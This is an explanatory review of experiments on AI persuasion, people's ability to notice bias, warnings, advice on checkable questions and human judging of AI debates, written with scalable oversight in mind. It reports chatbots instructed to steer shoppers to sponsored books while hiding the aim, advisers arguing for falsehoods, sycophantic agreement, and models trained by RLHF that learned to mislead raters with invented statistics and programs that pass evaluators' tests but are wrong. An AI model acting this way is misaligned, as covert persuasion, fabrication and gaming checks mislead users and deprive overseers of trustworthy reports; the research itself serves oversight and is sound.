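| Human persuaders | Average effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who reliably out-persuaded the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

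Training didn't make the debaters as persuasive as the AI. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.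 The limits also changed the AI's speed and message length, so the drop in claims may not be why it became less persuasive. But if it is, a supervisor could remove much of an AI's advantage over human experts by limiting the length and speed of its replies.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Persuasive conversations may also be rare outside experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from a chatbot that had to wait for a natural opening in the conversation.

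### What people noticed about the stronger arguer

Hackenburg and colleagues designed these experiments to measure persuasion, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether people notice it. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also didn't ask participants which they thought it was, because most took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations.

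People's ratings of their partners suggest that they recognised a strong arguer. In the fundraising experiment, they rated the AI higher than the canvassers on the strength of its arguments and on how much it taught them. When the researchers limited the speed and length of the AI's replies, both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100.

People could tell that they were hearing a lot of good-sounding arguments, but they were much worse at noticing false claims. Some models were considerably less accurate than others, yet the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". People's sense of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

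*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 people found a chatbot that shifted their moral judgements no more likeable or convincing than a control chatbot. The researchers took this as a sign that people were unaware of the influence. But ratings of a persuader can't show whether people realise their own views have moved, because someone could notice the influence and still rate both chatbots similarly. A study of 53 people could also easily miss a small difference in ratings.

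### A shopping assistant with something to sell

Salvi and colleagues asked people directly whether they had noticed any bias. Their 2,012 participants were regular e-book readers, who browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and chose one they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

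| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

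The detection score is the combined score described earlier. It is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were sponsored, or zero if the person reported no bias.

Most of the low scores came from people who had noticed no bias. When people did notice bias in a persuasive chatbot, the books they named were usually sponsored, even if the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Among people whose chatbot had those instructions, only 14.6% reported bias, but 68% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

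The chatbots' tactics may help explain why so few people noticed. They praised nearly all the sponsored books warmly, but praise alone didn't predict which books people chose. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The chatbots rarely made things up, so a shopper who checked every sentence for lies would have found few. To notice the bias, she would have had to compare how the chatbot described different books, or wonder what it could have said about the ones it didn't promote.

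Hiding the persuasion also weakened it. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the one that persuaded openly raised the share of people choosing those books by about 34 percentage points and the detection score by about 14. The one that hid its aim raised the share by about 14 and the score by about 6, so both effects were about 60% smaller. The secretive chatbot seems to have been less noticeable largely because it pushed less. For example, it tailored its pitch to the shopper less often and described the other books more fully. This is mildly reassuring, since a chatbot that could hide its aim without losing influence would be more worrying. But one experiment with models from late 2025 can't show that AI systems will always lose influence by hiding their aims.

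Labels and a warning made little difference to what people chose. With them, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, which could have been chance. The detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low given that the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a chatbot that openly labels its promotions isn't biased, in which case the score understates how many people noticed the promotion.

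People who had followed the chatbot's advice seemed no less happy with their choice. Everyone could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear differences between groups. People then learned which books were sponsored and could choose again. In the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had wanted their book still did. Perhaps they would have been just as happy with another book, but nobody lost much here. A chatbot that steered people towards the wrong loan or medicine could do far more harm.

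### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term persuasion knowledge for what people know about how and why others try to influence them. According to their theory, people respond differently to a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. For example, they may look for flaws in it or think less of the person behind it.

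Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured persuasion knowledge in 1,500 British adults. Each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and not to reveal this goal. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, that they had been aware of this during the chat, and that they could tell what strategies it was using.

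People who hadn't been warned averaged 4.6, somewhat above the midpoint of 4, which suggests that many of them had at least some idea of what the chatbot was doing. Their support for the policy still rose by an average of 12.6 points out of 100. They mostly disagreed that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, so they seem to have recognised the persuasion but not objected to it.

These people seem much more aware than the shoppers, probably in part because of the setting. They knew the chat was part of a campaign promoting the policy, and the chatbot argued for one side throughout. The shoppers had asked for help finding a book and had no obvious reason to suspect a sales pitch. The shoppers were also asked a harder question, because they had to report a bias and then identify the books involved, while these people had only to agree with a statement about persuasion. Nobody talked to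 a neutral chatbot, so we don't know how many people would have said it was trying to persuade them too.

A second group saw a prominent label saying that they were talking to an AI. The European Union has required chatbot providers to tell people this since August 2026. The group's support rose by 13.1 points, about the same as without the label. Even without the label, 98% of people knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

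A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They were more aware of the persuasion and argued back more. In this group, 15.5% openly disagreed at some point in the chat, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. So knowing what the AI was trying to do helped people, but knowing only that it was an AI did not.

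### Arguing back

People may argue less with an AI because they think it can't change its mind. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said this was because it can't really hold opinions or because its position is fixed in advance.

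This doesn't contradict the finding that AI labels have no effect, because Tomaino compared people who believed they were talking to an AI with people who believed they were talking to a human. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone knew it was an AI, with or without a label. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, which found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when people thought it was human. The subject could explain why Tomaino's result was different. Someone can keep rejecting morning exercise simply because they don't like it, so how hard they feel like arguing may matter more.

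A chatbot can move towards the views of the person it is debating. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), people debated controversial questions with GPT-4o, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The chatbot always started on the opposite side. Participants' views changed hardly more than those of a comparison group who only read a statement. The chatbot's position moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, almost always towards the participant's, and by about 1.5 points when it had personal information about the participant.

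Jiang and colleagues conclude that participants greatly underestimated how much the gap between the two positions closed. In the group whose chatbot had no personal information, the gap closed by about 1.8 points on the five-point scale, or 44% of the largest possible change. Participants also rated how similar the positions were at the start and at the end on a nine-point scale, and these ratings differed by 2.3 points, or 29% of the largest possible change. By this rough comparison, they noticed about two-thirds of the movement, which is fairly good, especially as the two scales measure slightly different things.

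Missing some of this movement can mislead people even if they don't change their minds. Someone who thinks the AI started out closer to her view, or that she persuaded it with good arguments, may take its agreement as support, when it may reflect only a tendency to please users. A supervisor who discusses a doubtful case with an AI could come away more confident in her original opinion without having heard any new evidence for it.

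### Warnings that reduce persuasion

A general warning may work about as well as a specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that usually argued against their view. Some had first read a short message saying that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this had no clear additional effect.

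Surprisingly, a paragraph of general advice halved persuasion here, while "Sponsored" labels on individual books had little effect on shoppers. This may be because people who disagree with an AI about politics already have a position to defend when the warning prompts them to argue. Shoppers who have never heard of any of the books have no favourite to defend, and the label doesn't help them work out which other book they would have liked better.

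Warnings can also appear during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a display that labels manipulative tactics in an AI's replies, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explains what hidden incentive they might serve. In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Those who had the display moved 78% less towards the belief the AI was promoting. In earlier interviews, one user said they had felt the AI was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until they saw the labels. People were less interested in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the AI subtler for the main experiment.

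People who learn of a tactic can also think less of the persuader but still be persuaded, as seems to have happened with the chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told*. People there were told how the chatbot was adapting its style to them. The other warnings were that an AI was trying to change people's minds, or might be, which probably gave them more reason to resist.

### Whether warnings make people better judges

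A warning that makes people resist bad arguments may make them resist good ones too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to persuade them of the economists' view.

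Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT had learned from data that favoured the opposing political party. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. People who saw this version changed their views 28% less than those who saw no message, and 22% of them gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. A milder message, that AI has biases its developers try to correct, had a smaller effect.

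People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued more with the AI. They were mostly resisting a sound argument rather than finding flaws in it, and the photograph of Altman was not evidence about whether tax cuts pay for themselves.

The formula for a judge's accuracy shows why it isn't enough to reduce persuasion. Suppose an AI persuades a judge in 80% of cases when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. If it is right half the time, her accuracy is

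½ + ½ (0.80 − 0.60) = 60%

Now suppose a warning halves her chance of being persuaded in both kinds of case, to 40% and 30%. Her accuracy becomes

½ + ½ (0.40 − 0.30) = 55%

The AI now misleads her half as often, but she also rejects many more true answers and makes more mistakes overall. As with opposing experts in court, a warning helps only if it lowers her acceptance of false answers more than her acceptance of true ones.

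None of these experiments with AI tested whether warnings do this, because none compared honest and misleading arguments under the same warning. Every participant in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* faced a manipulative AI, for instance, so we can't tell how the display would affect people getting honest advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which suggests their warning didn't make people distrust everything. DiGiuseppe and Robison did find a small fall in trust in AI chatbots. Even if general trust holds up, someone can still dismiss a good argument from the AI she is talking to. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical.

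Older research on advertising is more encouraging. In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught people to tell whether the authority figures in advertisements had relevant expertise. Afterwards, people found advertisements with bogus authorities less persuasive and those with genuine authorities more persuasive. The training worked best when the researchers also dispelled people's belief that deceptive persuasion doesn't work on them, which they called the illusion of invulnerability, by showing them that a deceptive advertisement had just fooled them.

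This training gave people a test they could apply themselves. Once they know to look, anyone can see that an actor in a white coat isn't a doctor. But a warning that an AI may be one-sided doesn't help people tell whether a particular argument is one-sided. Developers could more easily copy the other part of the training by showing new judges practice cases, with known answers, in which the AI had talked them into a mistake. This should make the judges more careful, though they would also need practice at accepting good arguments, or they might just become harder to persuade.

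### When persuasion is a good thing

Changing your mind because of good evidence isn't a mistake, even if a much better reasoner supplied it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%. Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to change such beliefs may have failed because the counterevidence wasn't compelling enough or didn't address people's own reasons. If so, these believers were more open to reason than many people assumed, and a warning against AI persuasion might have left them worse off.

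Hackenburg and colleagues' results also partly fit this more favourable view. The researchers offer three possible reasons why persuaders who make more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last is clearly bad reasoning, and we can't tell from the experiments how much each contributes. Some of the effect also lasted for months, which suggests that people weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

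But this defence works only if the claims are true, and people seem to respond to claims whether or not they are. In the same experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work from 2025 by Hackenburg's team, in which the most persuasive instructions told the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence. With these instructions, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

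Even a list of true claims can mislead. Suppose there are 40 good points in favour of a policy and 40 against it, and an AI explains 37 of the points in favour. The listener could check every claim and find nothing wrong, yet still be badly mistaken about how the evidence balances out. If she knew that the AI could have argued just as well for the other side, she should hardly change her mind, but she would need to hear the other side to know that.

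Persuasion by facts is therefore harmless only if the AI's success depends on having the better case. Researchers can't test this with policy questions, which have no established correct answers. They need questions with known answers to measure how often the AI leaves people with false beliefs.

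## Experiments on AI advice and answers that can be checked

When questions have known answers, researchers can also tell people afterwards whether they were right, and see whether those people trust the adviser less next time. Jones and colleagues, who set students the canoe puzzle, tested this in four experiments.

### Learning from an adviser's record

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general knowledge. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants and never with others. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

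In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The adviser therefore argued for a wrong answer, even if it had told the truth four times before. About half of the students learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of those who talked to a chatbot adopted its wrong answer on the fifth question.

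| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 3% would have switched by chance. Feedback clearly taught students to distrust a chatbot that kept being wrong, though about one in five still followed it. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make students less likely to follow the chatbot. They followed it 10 points more often than the chatbot that had always been right, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

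In the second experiment, nobody got feedback. The result was the same on questions that students felt unsure about, except that far more students gave in. In the fifth conversation, they gave in to the chatbot 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong.

This seems to conflict with older experiments in which people picked out accurate human or computer-generated advisers without being shown the correct answers. Those people could use how often an adviser agreed with them as a clue. Jones and colleagues removed that clue in the first four conversations by choosing two questions the student had got right and two the student had got wrong, so a truthful chatbot and a lying one each agreed with the student twice. That made the task harder than it would often be outside the laboratory.

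The students resisted some of the lies. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot won 81% of its disagreements with students who got no feedback when its answer was true, and 48% when it was false. Yet students who had spent four conversations with a lying chatbot trusted it no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. A supervisor could likewise reject several bad arguments from an AI system and still trust it as much as before.

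### AI advisers and human ones

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers had the same instructions to persuade as GPT-5, and everyone who took advice got feedback. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a human.

GPT-5 didn't need a good record to do this. It won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with someone, while human advisers won 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI advice starts high and that evidence of mistakes can lower it.

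However, GPT-5's record mattered more than a human's. On the fifth question, GPT-5 won 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55% if it had been right on two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Human advisers also tended to undermine good answers with bad explanations. When defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". These advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the subject, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-5 would compare with human experts.

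The adviser was right on half of the fifth questions, so the formula for a judge's accuracy gives the share of people who ended up with the right answer:

| Adviser | Wins with a true answer | Wins with a false answer | People left with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 57.5% |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 66% |

Half of the people were right before the conversation. GPT-5 changed more minds than the human advisers did, but it left fewer people with the right answer. Its truth advantage was 15 points, compared with 32 for the humans. The experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference, but we would expect such a difference if a strong enough arguer can make almost any case sound good.

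The human advisers may also have been bad at lying. When they had to argue against their own answer, they won 74% of the time if the answer they defended was true and only 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were much closer, at 56% and 43%. If the advisers were bad at lying, some of the advantage truth has in ordinary conversation comes from people's discomfort or clumsiness in defending what they don't believe, which an AI system might not share.

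### When true answers are easier to defend

Jones and colleagues also pooled the four experiments, using only conversations in which the chatbot's record couldn't have affected the comparison between true and false answers. When the chatbot disagreed with someone, it won 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% of the time when arguing for a false one.

The advantage depended heavily on people's initial confidence. Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident and 17 points for someone 90% confident. Almost all of this increase came from people who had the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For people who had the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

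People mainly resisted falsehoods when they already felt sure of the truth. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who knows the subject is more likely to see what is wrong with an argument. Scalable oversight can't rely much on this resistance, since supervisors will seldom be sure of the answer beforehand.

Conversation seems to have helped students a little in telling true answers from false ones. Some students in the third experiment instead got a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer without explaining it. Without feedback, false hints changed their minds at least as often as true ones in the first four rounds. But hints were much less persuasive than conversations overall, so talking to the chatbot also gave it a better chance to defend a lie, even though students had a chance to expose it.

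Some lies were too hard for the chatbot to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up and admitted the truth in 54% of conversations. Across all the experiments, the AI advisers gave up in 8% of conversations in which they were defending a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 in which they were defending the truth. GPT-5, which was tested after the researchers had removed the sourdough question, never gave up, so a judge can't count on future systems to admit the truth.

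People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion somewhat better. Those who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting it, even though they had answered more questions on those subjects correctly at the start.

These experiments probably overstate how easily AI can mislead people about everyday questions, partly because the puzzles were hard. Participants also earned no money for correct answers, so some may not have tried very hard. The comparison between feedback and no feedback included only undergraduates at one American university, who talked to the chatbot for a few minutes at a time in a single session.

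### A quiz with money at stake

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment with easier questions and cash rewards in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) added a follow-up and further analysis in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In the original experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and could earn money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money for winning them over. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

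People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Those who had a persuader did as follows:

| Persuader | Right answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Right answers when the persuader argued for a falsehood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it was honest, and hurt their scores more when it was dishonest. Over the whole quiz, people with Claude or a human persuader did about as well as people with no persuader.

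The truth may still have had an advantage, because people working alone had about 70 right answers to lose for every 30 wrong ones to fix. An honest Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, about 41% of the 29.8 points available. A dishonest Claude lowered it by 15.1 points, about 22% of the 70.2 points people had to lose. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude argued for, it corrected about 41% of the mistakes people would have made and changed about 22% of their right answers to wrong ones. The difference of roughly 20 points is similar to GPT-5's truth advantage in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. An adviser can therefore be better at defending the truth than falsehoods and still leave people no better off, if they would usually have been right without it.

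The quiz takers were much harder to mislead than the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The quiz takers could answer many of their questions from memory, such as whether the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong". A clever argument for the wrong answer is unlikely to persuade someone who already knows the right one. With the canoe, by contrast, people's intuitions already favour the wrong answer.

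### How Claude's lead shrank

Claude's influence also faded as the quiz went on. On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose the answer Claude argued for than the answer a human argued for. This lead shrank by about one point per question, to about four points by the tenth. Liu and colleagues found a clear decline only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Human persuaders did about as well at the end as at the beginning.

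People may have trusted Claude less after catching it in a lie. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. Someone who knows the answers would be less likely to follow bad advice anyway, so the drop doesn't prove that the lie changed their trust. But the rate barely fell with human persuaders, from 60.0% to 59.1%, and it's hard to see why knowledgeable people would resist only the AI.

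If that is right, people can learn from an AI's mistakes when they are certain that they are mistakes, as most people would be if an AI misnamed the first person on the Moon. The students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments may not have had that certainty. They were often confident about physics puzzles, but a wrong answer to a puzzle feels much like a right one.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. The model raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for the truth and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for a falsehood. Its influence again declined as the quiz went on, mainly when it argued for wrong answers.

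### Long messages and confident words

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used longer sentences and harder words. Liu and colleagues checked whether these differences could explain why people followed Claude's advice more often.

The best candidate explanation was the use of words that express complete certainty, such as "definitely" and "absolutely". Claude used more of them than the humans did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them often. Length alone was not a convincing explanation once the researchers accounted for other features of the messages. Milder words of emphasis and words that express doubt made no clear difference to how often people followed Claude.

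These results come from comparing messages after the experiment, so the messages with confident words may have been persuasive for some other reason. DeepSeek used more confident words than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Researchers could test whether confident wording itself persuades people by giving them the same argument in confident and cautious versions. Until then, a judge should probably ignore how sure an adviser sounds, at least when a developer has told it to win.

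### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Supervisors who can't tell which side is right can still help developers by admitting it, but AI advice may make them less willing to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. The researchers picked details that their chatbot nearly always got wrong.

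In the first experiment, people without access to the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it if they wished declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The second experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without the chatbot were 29.6% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right, while people with access to it were 75.9% confident and got 10% right. Those with access attempted more questions but gave fewer correct answers, so the chatbot must have led some of them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

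Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their earnings unchanged if they said they didn't know. These participants asked the chatbot for help less often and got 17% of the questions right, but they still declined to answer only 2%. That works out to an average loss of about 6 cents per question, when answering "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing. People who had the same payments but no chatbot lost about 1 cent per question.

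Reminding people of the payments before every question had a little more effect. People with the chatbot then declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had deliberately chosen questions the chatbot was likely to get wrong. Someone who has usually had good answers from AI could reasonably expect another one. Still, the experiment shows that when that expectation is wrong, people can give up an honest "I don't know" for a confident mistake, with nothing in the answer to show that it's wrong.

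A developer who relied on these judges' verdicts would find it much harder to tell guesses from knowledge. If the judges had recorded their confidence before getting the advice, the developer could at least see how much it rose afterward, but confidence would also rise in a judge who had learned something.

### When ratings become the target

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This can lead to reward hacking, because raters may approve of wrong answers that look right.

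Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that they had not told to mislead anyone. One answered questions about passages several thousand words long and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward based on chatbot users' general preferences. They had seen that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval.

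Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the answers and 10 students who knew how to program judged the programs. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges approved more outputs from the trained models, although the models had hardly improved at the tasks. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts were wrong, and how often they approved a wrong output.

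| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the first kind of training, readers choosing between two answers did worse than chance. They also put 100% confidence in more of the wrong answers. Programmers became more likely to accept a wrong program with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues treat the confidence results as preliminary, partly because they designed the payments to discourage people from saying they were unsure.

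The evaluators kept putting in effort after the models were trained. Readers still used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. One reader accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", when the model had made the statistics up. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people wrote. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

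When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward, rather than training itself, had caused the problem. The models were tiny by today's standards and the time limits were tight, so we can learn little about current systems from the exact figures. But a developer who spot-checks a model's answers may still be fooled in the same way as the original raters, and could easily conclude that the model has improved.

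### Ratings for accuracy and ratings for manners

People can also give low ratings to a more accurate system. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested several versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to put agreement first even at the expense of the facts, and a third had no special instructions. All the versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

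When a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer, the one that put accuracy first finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the one that put agreement first.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the version that put accuracy first averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. Although the accuracy-first version was instructed to be polite, people also found it less respectful than the one that always tried to agree.

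The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policy, which had no right answers, so the results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The versions also differed in warmth, so people may have disliked the accurate one's manner more than its willingness to disagree. In a separate writing task with 198 people, the versions made no clear difference to the quality of the finished emails.

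Still, training a model on these satisfaction ratings would make it less like the version that was best at sticking to the truth. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments were at least trying to judge correctness. Ratings of how much people liked a conversation are an even less direct measure of it. Developers could avoid some of this problem by asking about accuracy and manner separately, though raters who can't check the facts may let one answer influence the other.

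### Where feedback runs out

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why people rarely get the quick, reliable feedback that helped their students. People mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. Advice about diets or investments may take years to prove right or wrong. Someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether to blame the chatbot that helped with the application. Many disputes about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

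Supervisors of very capable AI would have the same difficulties. Feedback on practice questions would help them recognise a system that is often wrong, as it helped the students. But it could make them more vulnerable to a system that is honest only when someone can check its answers.

The students whose chatbot had told the truth four times were much more likely to accept its first lie, on the fifth question, if feedback had confirmed its earlier answers. Their trust was reasonable, since an adviser with a perfect record is usually worth listening to and they had no way of knowing that the fifth question was different.

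A better test would be to choose hard questions at random after the AI has answered them, then spend whatever time and money it takes to find the right answers. The AI would have no way to predict which answers someone would check, and its record would cover the kind of question supervisors need help with. But this works only if somebody can eventually find the answer. If the question is whether a new AI system is safe to release, the first clear feedback may come after the release has gone wrong.

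## Experiments with human judges of debates

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers can only test it on questions they already know the answers to. They usually choose questions that the judges can't answer alone and see whether hearing a debate helps.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments in which people judge debates in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that aligning AI with human values raises questions about human reasoning, emotion and bias that only experiments on people can answer. AI systems at the time couldn't hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. VentureBeat's *OpenAI social science not just computer science is critical for AI* describes one set-up, in which two people argue about whatever they like while a third judges.

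### Stories that the judge can't read

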